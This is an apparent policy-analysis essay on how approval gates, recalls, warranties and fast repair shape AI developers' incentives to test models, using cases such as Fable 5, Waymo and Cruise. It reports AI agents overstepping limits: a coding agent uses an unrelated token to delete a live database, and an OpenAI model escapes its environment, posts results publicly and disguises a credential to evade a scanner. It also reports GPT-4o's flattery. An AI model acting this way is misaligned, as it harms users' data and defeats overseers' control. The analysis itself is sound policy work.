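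Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But if Anthropic's account is right, more testing of the usual kind would not have prevented the suspension. The company's listing prospectus warns investors that similar restrictions could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A developer that can't tell what would trigger a block will treat it as a general cost of doing business, like the flat fee. This is a good argument for the defined procedure and published grounds that Amodei wants, even for people who want the government to block more models than he does.

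### Anthropic's voluntary delays

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had started to delay its own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports three measures:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety by then.
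- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models.

The pretraining delay is the closest of these to a gate, because its length depends on the results. It also gives some support to the idea that companies use waiting time for checking. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But the number of issues fixed in those systems doesn't show how much more testing the company's models received.

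The 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model, however well the model has done in tests. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the gap to competition and pressure from investors, which is plausible, because a company that waits alone falls behind rivals that don't. A law would impose the same delay on every developer it covered.

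Anthropic examines its own models and can end any of the delays when it likes. In October it agreed to outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but METR can't stop a release. OpenAI has also slowed down voluntarily. Parekh reports that it paused training of its most capable models in September, and that its leaders have since called for shared limits on AI capability without naming any government role in enforcing them.

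### Who examines the models

Amodei writes in his own essay that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he predicts that AI will overload the system by producing many more drug candidates. An examiner of AI models could have the same problem sooner, because developers replace their models within months. If a model is worth $2 million a day, a year in the queue would cost its developer $730 million, and the model would probably be obsolete by the end.

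A deadline prevents this but can allow a model to be released before its evaluation is finished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that the rule would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Developers could overload CAISI by submitting models at the same time or sending more material than its staff could read, and Congress could weaken the rule by cutting CAISI's budget.

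Examining only important changes would limit the workload. Anthropic's framework requires a new public report when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones, or when its safeguards are materially weaker than those of a comparable model. Most small updates would then skip the process, which would also avoid delaying urgent repairs. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as material, and developers would have an interest in calling their updates minor.

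People also disagree about whether the examiners should work for the government. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Anthropic would start with private evaluators and let a government agency supplement or replace them later. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. The institute points out that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry.

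Private evaluators also have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them, because lenient evaluators will get more business. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially in high-stakes cases. Paying evaluators from a common fund would also help. Either measure seems much safer than a rule that payment must not affect independence, which is very hard to check from outside. Aviation regulation, the model for Amodei's proposal, has had a similar problem. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own employees do much of its certification work, and in 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX with a flight-control design that contributed to two fatal crashes.

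Even an honest examiner can only reward the testing it knows how to check. A developer that knows the examination in advance may train its model to pass it, and spend less on looking for faults the examiner won't see. Keeping some tests secret and changing them often would reduce this problem. Large questions remain about how reliable the tests are and whether the biggest developers would shape them to keep out competitors. The $500 million and $1 billion thresholds at least exempt small companies from the process.

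### What a blocked release shares with a respin

An approval process that can block a release reproduces more of a respin's six features than liability or insurance does. When a release is blocked, the developer starts losing sales immediately, and it can estimate the loss from its own sales forecasts. It can usually survive the loss because it still has the old model to sell, although a startup with a single product might not. The loss is also fairly hard to pass on. An insurer could in theory cover delays, but it would have the usual trouble telling careful developers from careless ones. Customers do bear part of the burden, since they have to wait for a better model.

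Government approval penalizes faults less reliably than a chip respin does. A chip designer has to pay for a respin whether or not an official agrees that the chip is faulty. Under an approval requirement, a faulty AI model costs its developer nothing unless the examiner has the time, the access and the right test to find the fault. If the government requires only notice, or tests models without the power to block their release, even a fault it finds doesn't hold up the release, and the developer has only its reputation and later lawsuits to worry about.

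The developer's loss also depends little on how dangerous the fault is. In the example, a developer loses $200 million if the examiner stops its model, whether the fault would have done $10 million of harm or $10 billion. Delaying a less popular model with the more dangerous fault might cost its developer only $5 million, which is too little to make any testing worthwhile. For such a model, an approval requirement protects the public only if the examiner catches the fault.

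## A duty to recall released models

Some faults appear only once people are using a model. A recall duty requires the company, at its own expense, to withdraw, disable or repair a released model with such a fault.

American car law shows how a recall duty works. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no agency approves a new model before it goes on sale. A maker that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the owners, then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its value. A safety defect is a fault that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death. NHTSA can order a recall if the maker doesn't act, and the maker can contest the order in court. Most makers start the recall themselves, knowing that the agency could force one.

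### When a model is defective

A defect is much harder to identify in an AI model than in a car with failing brakes, because users who try hard enough can get a harmful answer out of any model. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over one narrow way around their safeguards would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. A recall standard that no model can meet would work like a flat release fee and would not reward testing.

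A workable definition needs some measure of severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for judging a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards:

- how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic wants to use these scores to decide how urgently to respond, and it published them just after losing an argument with the government about severity. Still, a recall law could use something similar. The first criterion is especially useful because it compares the model with what is already available. Faults that occur without an attacker, such as an agent deleting its user's files, would need a different test, perhaps based on how often the previous model did the same.

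### A quick update compared with a suspension

The cost of a recall depends mainly on whether the product stays in service. In the testing model from earlier sections, a repair costs $1 million and the new AI model earns its developer $2 million a day more than the old one. The table assumes that every serious fault leads to the response shown.

| Response to a fault | Cost to the developer | Testing before release | Chance of a fault that remains |
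|---|---|---|---|
| Update while the model stays in service | $1 million | none | 90% |
| Withdrawal for 3 days | $7 million | none | 90% |
| Suspension for 19 days | $39 million | $11 million | 51% |
| Suspension for 50 days | $101 million | $30 million | 20% |

A suspension must last about 11 days before any testing pays for itself, and it must last 50 days to match a respin. If only half of serious faults led to the 50-day suspension and the rest to a quick update, spending on testing would fall from $30 million to about $17 million.

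A recall law that developers can satisfy with an update therefore adds little to what they would do anyway. To change how much they test, the law would have to keep the model out of service until someone had tested the update.

### Robotaxi recalls

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has made several cheap recalls. In autumn 2025 some of its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November, decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, and filed the report eight days later. By then it had no cars left to repair, and it had no owners to notify because it owns all the cars.

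The filing lists no time off the road and no cost. Waymo presumably paid for some engineering and testing, plus 12 traffic citations. The update may not have fully worked. Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the final version.

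Two more recalls followed within about six months. The first, in May 2026, covered 3,791 robotaxis and concerned flooded roads. Electrek (2026) notes that Waymo's recalls reach nearly every affected vehicle because the company controls its whole fleet. The second covered more than 3,800 vehicles and came after at least 13 incidents in which cars drove into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026).

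Three Waymo cars drove into another freeway construction zone on 5 November, after that second recall. The following week, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also stopped passenger rides on freeways in its markets outside California. Chen's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026) reports a further recall soon afterwards.

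California in effect allowed an update first and restricted the service when the fault came back. This seems fair and encourages companies to report faults early, but it mostly rewards testing the repair. Suppose a developer can fix a known fault and thoroughly check the fix for $10 million, and faces a suspension only if the fix fails. The first fault then costs the developer about $10 million, which in the testing model is still too little to justify any testing before release.

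The same department had treated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, much more harshly. On 2 October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then hit her and dragged her as it pulled over. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date and required Cruise to satisfy the department before the company could return. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 vehicles. Smart Cities Dive (2023) reported that the company updated its supervised test cars over the air but had to repair the driverless ones before they went back into service.

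Cruise never resumed driverless rides for the public. General Motors linked $478 million in restructuring charges for 2023 to the halt, about half a million dollars per recalled vehicle. It stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The software fault was only part of the reason. The suspension also rested on a finding that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and the business was already losing money heavily. But the case shows that a suspension can cost as much as several respins, and that a company with only one product may not survive it.

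### Intel's Pentium replacement

The chip industry's best-known recall began in 1994, after the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly. A few entries were missing from the lookup table the chip used for division. Intel had already found the error and was correcting it in new chips. It estimated that an ordinary user would get a wrong answer once every 27,000 years, and at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division.

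On 20 December, Intel agreed to replace any flawed Pentium on request, after customers complained and IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip. No agency had ordered a recall. Intel took a charge of $475 million for replacements and unsold stock, in a year when its net profit was about $2.3 billion.

Replacing the chips cost Intel hundreds of times the price of a mask set at the time, and the company later used formal verification much more for its arithmetic circuits. A respin costs about the same however many chips the designer hopes to sell, whereas the cost of replacing chips grows with the number already sold. A developer that repairs a hosted AI model on its own servers has no equivalent replacement cost.

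### Two withdrawals of AI models

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 was about as cheap as a recall can be. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish what the withdrawal cost, but it probably lost few sales because users had the old version to go back to.

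According to OpenAI, its automated tests and a trial with users had gone well, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Rolling it back cost almost nothing, yet OpenAI still promised to treat such problems as a reason to stop a launch, presumably because the episode was embarrassing. The testing model leaves out embarrassment as an incentive to test, though this incentive depends on users noticing the fault.

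The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led to a longer withdrawal. It began three days after the models' release and lasted 19 days, by McCann's (2026) count in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 a few days before the withdrawal ended. The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

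Anthropic has not said what the suspension cost. Its other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to Opus. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists Opus at $25 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces) and Fable at $50. Anthropic therefore kept up to half the revenue from each token that customers moved to Opus, and it may have spent less producing that token. FutureSearch left its central forecast for Anthropic's revenue unchanged at $93 billion a year by May 2027.

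The order had a larger effect on FutureSearch's pessimistic scenarios. Its estimated chance that Anthropic would list its shares by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of its range for the company's value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. Much of the decline reversed when the order ended, and Anthropic priced its shares in November, earlier than FutureSearch had expected. Investors seem to have had more to fear from a suspension with no known end than from 19 days of lost sales.

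People also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to repair the model first. FutureSearch reports that David Sacks accused the company of refusing to fix the jailbreak. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), the security executive Chris Wysopal says the normal response is to tell the company and let it patch the flaw. A recall law could settle such disputes by setting a deadline for repair and allowing a suspension only after that deadline. The law would also have to deal with reports from rivals. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also sells competing models, and a company in that position has good reasons to look for faults and to exaggerate them.

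### Recall powers in Europe and the United States

Under the EU AI Act, withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching new customers, and recalling it means getting it back from existing ones, taking it out of service or disabling it. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system doesn't meet them must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the businesses that distribute and use it. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities. National authorities can order the same measures and set a deadline of at most 15 working days.

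A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A major repair could therefore keep a system out of service until the new assessment was complete, while a small patch would not. This is close to the distinction that matters for testing, although most providers would do the assessment themselves.

The European Commission can order the recall of a general-purpose model, but it can first open a discussion with the developer and accept binding promises instead. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not set a minimum suspension, so a developer that repairs its model quickly may lose very little.

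No American agency has a general power to recall AI models. NHTSA can act on software in cars, and the Food and Drug Administration on software that counts as a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Those orders settled cases about privacy and unfair business practices, and the Commission would have trouble using the same powers against a model whose only fault was poor testing.

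The export-control order is the nearest thing so far to a recall of a frontier model. FutureSearch identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence. That makes it fast, but export law governs who receives a technology. It does not define a defective model, require compensation for customers or set a standard that a repair must meet.

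### Customers who depend on the model

Suspending a model also imposes costs on the businesses that use it, and the developer may owe them nothing. A business that has built a product on the model has to adapt its instructions to another model, test everything again and perhaps turn customers away. If 10,000 businesses each spent $10,000 on this, they would lose $100 million in total, as much as a respin costs.

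In the Fable case, Wysopal pointed out that the order hurt defenders as well as attackers, because companies use such models to find flaws in their own code. The new classifier added in the repair also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The models had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on them heavily. Withdrawing a model after a year would be much more disruptive. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 to make way for GPT-5, so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying customers within days.

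Customers' dependence on a model also makes the threat of suspension less believable. A regulator may hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on, and a developer that expects this has less reason to test its most widely used model. Requiring developers to keep the previous version running would protect customers and make regulators more willing to act. It would also reduce the developer's losses, so a suspension would have to last longer to have the same effect on testing.

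### How a suspension compares with a respin

Suspending a hosted model has several of the features that make a respin effective. The developer loses sales as soon as the suspension begins, and the authorities can act quickly. Fable 5 was suspended after three days on sale, and Cruise lost its permits within about three weeks of the accident. Millions of users will also find faults that an examiner with a few weeks and a fixed set of tests would miss, but they discover these faults through use, so some harm occurs before the suspension.

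A suspension is much less certain to follow a fault than a respin is. Waymo had made three recalls without a suspension before California restricted it, and a developer can reasonably expect to be allowed to patch a fault instead. The size of the loss is also hard to predict, since neither Cruise nor Anthropic knew at the start how long its suspension would last. An insurer could cover some of the lost income, and customers bear part of the disruption whatever the contract says. A fixed minimum suspension for serious faults would make the loss more predictable, but also give developers a stronger reason to hide those faults. The law would have to punish concealment more heavily than the fault, as California arguably did with Cruise.

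### Weights that people have downloaded

None of this works for an open-weight model. Waymo could update every car because it owned them all, and Intel could at least offer new chips to people who asked. Someone who downloads a model's weights has a complete copy that works without any connection to the developer. The developer usually doesn't know who has copies, can't change or disable them, and can't stop people from sharing them or training new versions from them. It can delete its own download page, ask other sites to do the same, publish a warning and offer a corrected model, but users can ignore all of these steps and keep the faulty version.

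In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later. They said they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights soon posted copies elsewhere.

A recall duty creates the wrong incentives for open-weight models. Their developers lose little by taking down a free download, while developers of hosted models, who can actually remove a fault, risk losing sales. If the law penalised developers only through recalls, it would favour releases that nobody can undo. For open weights, the incentive to test has to come from something that doesn't depend on getting the copies back, such as liability that continues after release or a check before the first download.

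## Warranties and indemnities in AI contracts

Liability, approval and recall all depend on courts or officials, and compulsory insurance needs a new law. A business that buys access to an AI model could pressure the developer without any of these, by refusing to sign a contract unless the developer promises to pay when the model fails. That promise could be a warranty about how the model will perform, or an indemnity covering the customer's losses or legal claims that others bring against the customer.

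### The case for contract

Customers usually know their own losses better than a regulator or developer. A hospital can estimate the cost of a wrong dose, and a florist knows that a badly worded advert would cost it very little. Each could ask for the amount of testing that suits its risk.

Customers can also learn something from a warranty about testing they can't observe. In the testing model from earlier sections, a developer that spends $30 million on testing has a 20% chance of a serious fault, and one that spends nothing has a 90% chance. If each promised its customers a total of $100 million for a serious fault, the first would expect to pay $20 million and the second $90 million. The second would have to charge $70 million more for the same promise or decline to make it.

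Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in early 2025 that contracts are probably the best way for companies that do business with each other to divide the cost of foreseeable harms. Under his proposal, AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate a contract for the commercial use of AI agents, with terms based on the estimated risk of that use. If a business was automating routine office work, the developer might provide millions of dollars of coverage beyond the business's own insurance, but it might accept much less of a hospital's risk. The contracts could also compensate injured outsiders. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models' training, security and test results. In return, developers would get a shield against tort claims.

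Ball presents this as one idea among several and thinks a more familiar compromise, such as legal protection for developers that follow a regulator's standards or industry best practice, may be wiser in the near term. The proposal does not cover catastrophes. Ball thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

The tort shield is the hardest part to defend. One reader of Ball's essay objected that a bystander has no contract with the developer, and that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what they could win in court without a contract. The developer and the customer would negotiate the bystander's compensation, and both would save money by keeping it low. Lawmakers could prevent that by setting minimum terms, but they would then have to estimate the harm themselves, which contracts were supposed to make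 unnecessary.

### What developers promise now

The standard terms of the largest developers contain very little of this. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. (ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records a newer OpenAI version in force since January 2026, so some details may differ now.)

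| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | The service will materially match its documentation |
| Promise that outputs are accurate | None | None |
| Most the developer will pay | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Customer's lost profits | Not covered | Not covered, with exceptions such as gross negligence and security breaches |
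| Claims the developer covers without a cap | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers without a cap | Those over its inputs and prohibited uses | Those over its applications, its content and prohibited uses |

OpenAI's promise that its service will match its documentation gives customers some protection, but OpenAI writes that documentation. Anthropic also makes customers responsible for checking whether outputs suit their purpose, and requires them to warn their own users to check factual claims before relying on them.

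The model developer Cohere also caps its liability at 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas. The contract-rating firm TermScout reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17% warranted that their product would match its documentation.

The last row of the table matters most for testing. Suppose a company builds a medical app on OpenAI's model, and an injured patient sues OpenAI. Under the May 2025 agreement, the company must cover OpenAI's costs without a cap because the claim relates to the company's application. If the company can pay, the lawsuit costs OpenAI almost nothing and gives it little financial reason to be more careful.

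OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for supervising the agents they use and for what those agents do. The terms also exclude beta services from every warranty and indemnity. Customers can reasonably take the beta label as a warning, but the exclusion also means that a developer has the fewest obligations for its least-tested products.

### Copyright claims and Anthropic's prospectus

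Customers can sometimes get a strong promise from AI developers without new law, as they did with copyright. In the last four months of 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would defend business customers against copyright claims over AI outputs. Customers were worried about these claims, and a developer that offered no protection risked losing customers to one that did.

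Copyright is unusually well suited to an uncapped indemnity because the developer chooses the training data and can filter outputs that copy it, while the customer can do much less to prevent infringement. A claim is also a lawsuit with a definite cost, so nobody has to decide whether the model was good enough. However, OpenAI withdraws the indemnity if the customer modifies the output or ignores the relevant filters, and Anthropic withdraws it to the extent that the customer's changes caused the claim.

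Sellers reports that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. The company's standard terms also exclude indemnities from the liability cap. The $1.5 billion copyright settlement mentioned earlier gives an idea of how large these claims can get, although that claim was against Anthropic itself, not its customers.

The company is less sure that its caps will protect it elsewhere. Customers and users could bring claims over agents that act outside their instructions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), which is based on an earlier version of the prospectus. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims. Much depends on whether courts treat AI as a product or a service,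 and Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026) reports that the company calls this an open question. If courts set the caps aside, customers could recover much more, but neither side can price that possibility when they sign.

### Recovering a $20 million loss

Suppose a customer pays $1 million a year for an AI model, and a fault in the model costs the customer $20 million. The table compares three remedies. The first is a service credit, a discount on the next bill, which here is 10% of one month's fees. The last two columns show, based on the testing model, how many such customers a single fault would have to harm for the developer to test at all, and for it to test as much as a chip designer facing a $100 million respin. Both columns are based on every customer claiming and the developer paying promptly.

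| Remedy | Customer recovers | Customers harmed before any testing pays | Customers harmed to match a respin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service credit | About $8,300 | About 2,700 | 12,000 |
| Warranty capped at annual fees | $1 million | 23 | 100 |
| Uncapped warranty | $20 million | 2 | 5 |

The cap leaves this customer to bear 95% of its loss, but a warranty would still put pressure on the developer. A fault in a widely used model could harm hundreds of businesses at once, and a hundred payments of $1 million would equal the cost of a respin. The current terms are so weak because they include almost no performance promises that the developer could breach. A modest warranty with the existing cap would probably do more to encourage testing than a higher cap with no warranty.

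Excluding lost profits can limit what a customer recovers as much as a liability cap does. If a customer lost $19.5 million in profits and spent $500,000 on repairs, a warranty with that exclusion would cover only the $500,000, even if it had no cap.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real loss of this kind. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but when it hit a credential problem, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. A business that uses Cursor normally contracts with Cursor, so it could not rely on any promise Anthropic had made. Anthropic's standard terms would not have helped much either,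 because they exclude lost data and revenue.

Developers have a reasonable argument for refusing to cover such losses. If the customer in the example had a 5% chance each year of losing $20 million, full cover would cost $1 million a year and double its bill. Customers can often reduce the risk more cheaply themselves, by keeping separate backups or having a person check important outputs. If the developer covered every loss, customers would have less reason to take these precautions, and careful customers would subsidize careless ones. This justifies leaving the customer with some of the loss, but not all of it, because customers can't fix the model.

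### Promises that customers can measure

A performance warranty has to specify a task, a way of scoring it and a score that counts as failure. A general-purpose model has no fixed task. Its results depend on the customer's instructions, data and connected software, and two experts may disagree about whether a legal memo or a marketing plan is good. The developer may also replace the model several times during the contract. A developer that promised an average score on public benchmarks could keep that promise even if the model failed at the customer's work.

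Uptime is much easier to verify than the safety of a model's answers, because either side can record whether the service responded. Service credits for downtime are therefore common, but a model can be available all year and still give dangerous answers.

Error rates on a narrow task are also measurable. Suppose a model reads invoices, and the developer expects it to get 2% wrong. Each month an outside firm checks a random sample of 1,000, and the developer pays if more than 30 are wrong. A model with a 2% error rate would fail this test by bad luck in only about 1% of months. If an update raised the error rate to 4%, the model would fail in more than nine months out of ten, so the developer would almost certainly pay for the bad update within weeks.

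The customer must keep the sample representative and hidden from the developer, who could otherwise tune the model to it. The two sides must also agree on what happens when the invoices change, for example because the customer expands into a new country.

### Insured guarantees and government buyers

An insurer can back a promise like this. Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming models since 2018. It examines a model's results on the task before setting a premium, so an outsider with its own money at stake checks the model. Such cover helps small developers most, because customers may doubt that a startup could pay a claim.

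A developer pays out on a performance guarantee sooner than it would pay damages, so insurance can't add pressure to test by making it pay earlier. If the developer can afford to honor the guarantee, insuring it will at best leave the incentive to test unchanged, and will weaken that incentive if the premium only partly reflects testing.

Governments are large enough to ask for better terms than most businesses get. The US government's standard clause for commercial purchases, which agencies can change, includes a warranty that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract. The clause normally excludes liability for indirect losses, much as developers' own terms do. Federal law prevents agencies from making open-ended promises to cover legal claims against a supplier, so a developer can't pass those costs to an agency as it can to a business.

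Agencies may still start from the developer's contract terms. The reseller Carahsoft includes a version of OpenAI's services agreement among its terms for federal buyers. A government could get more than those terms offer by making specific tests a condition of purchase. Because a hosted model is largely the same for everyone, the tests would also benefit other customers. This also discourages private customers from bargaining for such tests, since each would be paying mostly to protect others.

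### People who cannot negotiate

Most users accept standard terms or go without. OpenAI's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, cap liability at $100 or what the user paid over the past 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, and someone who uses the free version at most $100. Consumer law overrides some such limits, but few people will pursue a claim that small on their own. Even Anthropic's business customers give up the right to join a class action and have to take disputes to private arbitration, which may keep other customers from hearing about a fault.

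Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports a suit against OpenAI over attacks by its agents. A victim who has no contract with the developer never agreed to a liability cap and can sue for the full loss, but has no warranty to rely on and must use tort law, with its problems of proof and delay. Contracts can then make a customer who did nothing wrong pay for that loss. Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

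### Contracts judged by the respin's six features

The next table separates the contracts developers offer now from a warranty with an agreed monthly test, like the one for invoices.

| Feature of a respin's cost | Current standard terms | Warranty with an agreed test |
|---|---|---|
| Falls on the firm that released the product | Mainly for copyright claims | Yes |
| The fault sets it off | No, the customer has to bring a claim | Yes |
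| Near certain | No | Yes, for faults the test measures |
| Comes within months | Rarely | Yes |
| Known and payable | Yes, apart from the uncapped indemnities | Yes, if it has a cap |
| Hard to pass on | No, customers cover many outside claims | Partly, because an insurer can take it over |

On these features, a tested warranty is closer to a respin than damages, premiums or a regulator's decision are, and it requires no new law. But it rewards testing only for the task in the contract. A developer that warranted how well its model reads invoices would test that carefully before every update, but would have no extra reason to test whether the same model, working as an agent, might delete a customer's database.

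## The case for keeping release and repair cheap

A warranty, like a regulator's examination, rewards a developer for finding the faults that somebody thought to test for, but people who want release to stay cheap worry more about unanticipated faults. They argue that developers discover these mainly by letting people use a model, and that quick repair then limits the damage. On this view, a hosted model's low repair cost makes it safer than a chip, and a law that raised that cost would remove the advantage.

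### Learning from use

OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. It releases a series of gradually more capable models, watches how people use and misuse each one, and applies what it learns to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) presents the policy as a change of mind. The company at first held back GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses, because it expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ability. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expects steady improvement, so it thinks experience with the current model is the best preparation for the next. It adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

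The argument is strongest if each model fails in much the same ways as the one before. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it encountered this problem in 2026.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they hit a security restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once got out of its restricted environment and posted results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only internally. Another time, it disguised a credential so that a scanner would not block it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour.

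OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

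This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for keeping public release cheap, because the only users were inside OpenAI and the company was monitoring them. The public posting also happened during an internal evaluation, so longer tests might have found that fault without any deployment. OpenAI quickly closed the post but couldn't fully reverse it, because several people had already seen the result and used it in their own work. The result was only a faster way to train a small language model, but private data would have been just as hard to get back.

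According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the 2025 post for a different reason, because he thought it pushed the company towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer that relies on release to find dangers will seldom have such evidence beforehand.

OpenAI's view of testing gets some support from the FDA, which doesn't sell AI models. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the agency warns that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample to be practical, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell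 & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

### When fast repair can replace testing

How much fast repair helps depends on whether the harm builds up over time or happens all at once. The table compares a fault that does $1 million of harm a day with one that does $1 billion of irreversible harm the first time it occurs and $1 million a day after that. The last column uses the testing model from earlier sections to give the amount of testing that minimises testing costs plus expected harm to everyone.

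| Harm | Time until repair | Total harm from the fault | Best amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | 1 day | $1 million | none |
| $1 million a day | 60 days | $60 million | $20 million |
| $1 billion at once, then $1 million a day | 1 day | $1.001 billion | $76 million |
| $1 billion at once, then $1 million a day | 60 days | $1.06 billion | $77 million |

For the slow-acting fault, repair within a day can replace testing altogether. A developer that needed 60 days to make the repair would have to spend $20 million on testing and would still leave $20 million of expected harm. With one-day repair, the expected harm is $0.9 million without any testing, so fast repair saves about $39 million per release. Fast repair makes almost no difference to the second fault, because nearly all the harm happens before anyone can respond.

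The time until repair includes the time it takes to notice the fault. If a developer needs 59 days to discover a problem and one day to fix it, the harm is still $60 million. With these numbers, testing pays for itself if a fault would last more than about 22 days. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was easy to see, but a coding agent that leaves subtle security holes in its customers' software might go unnoticed for months.

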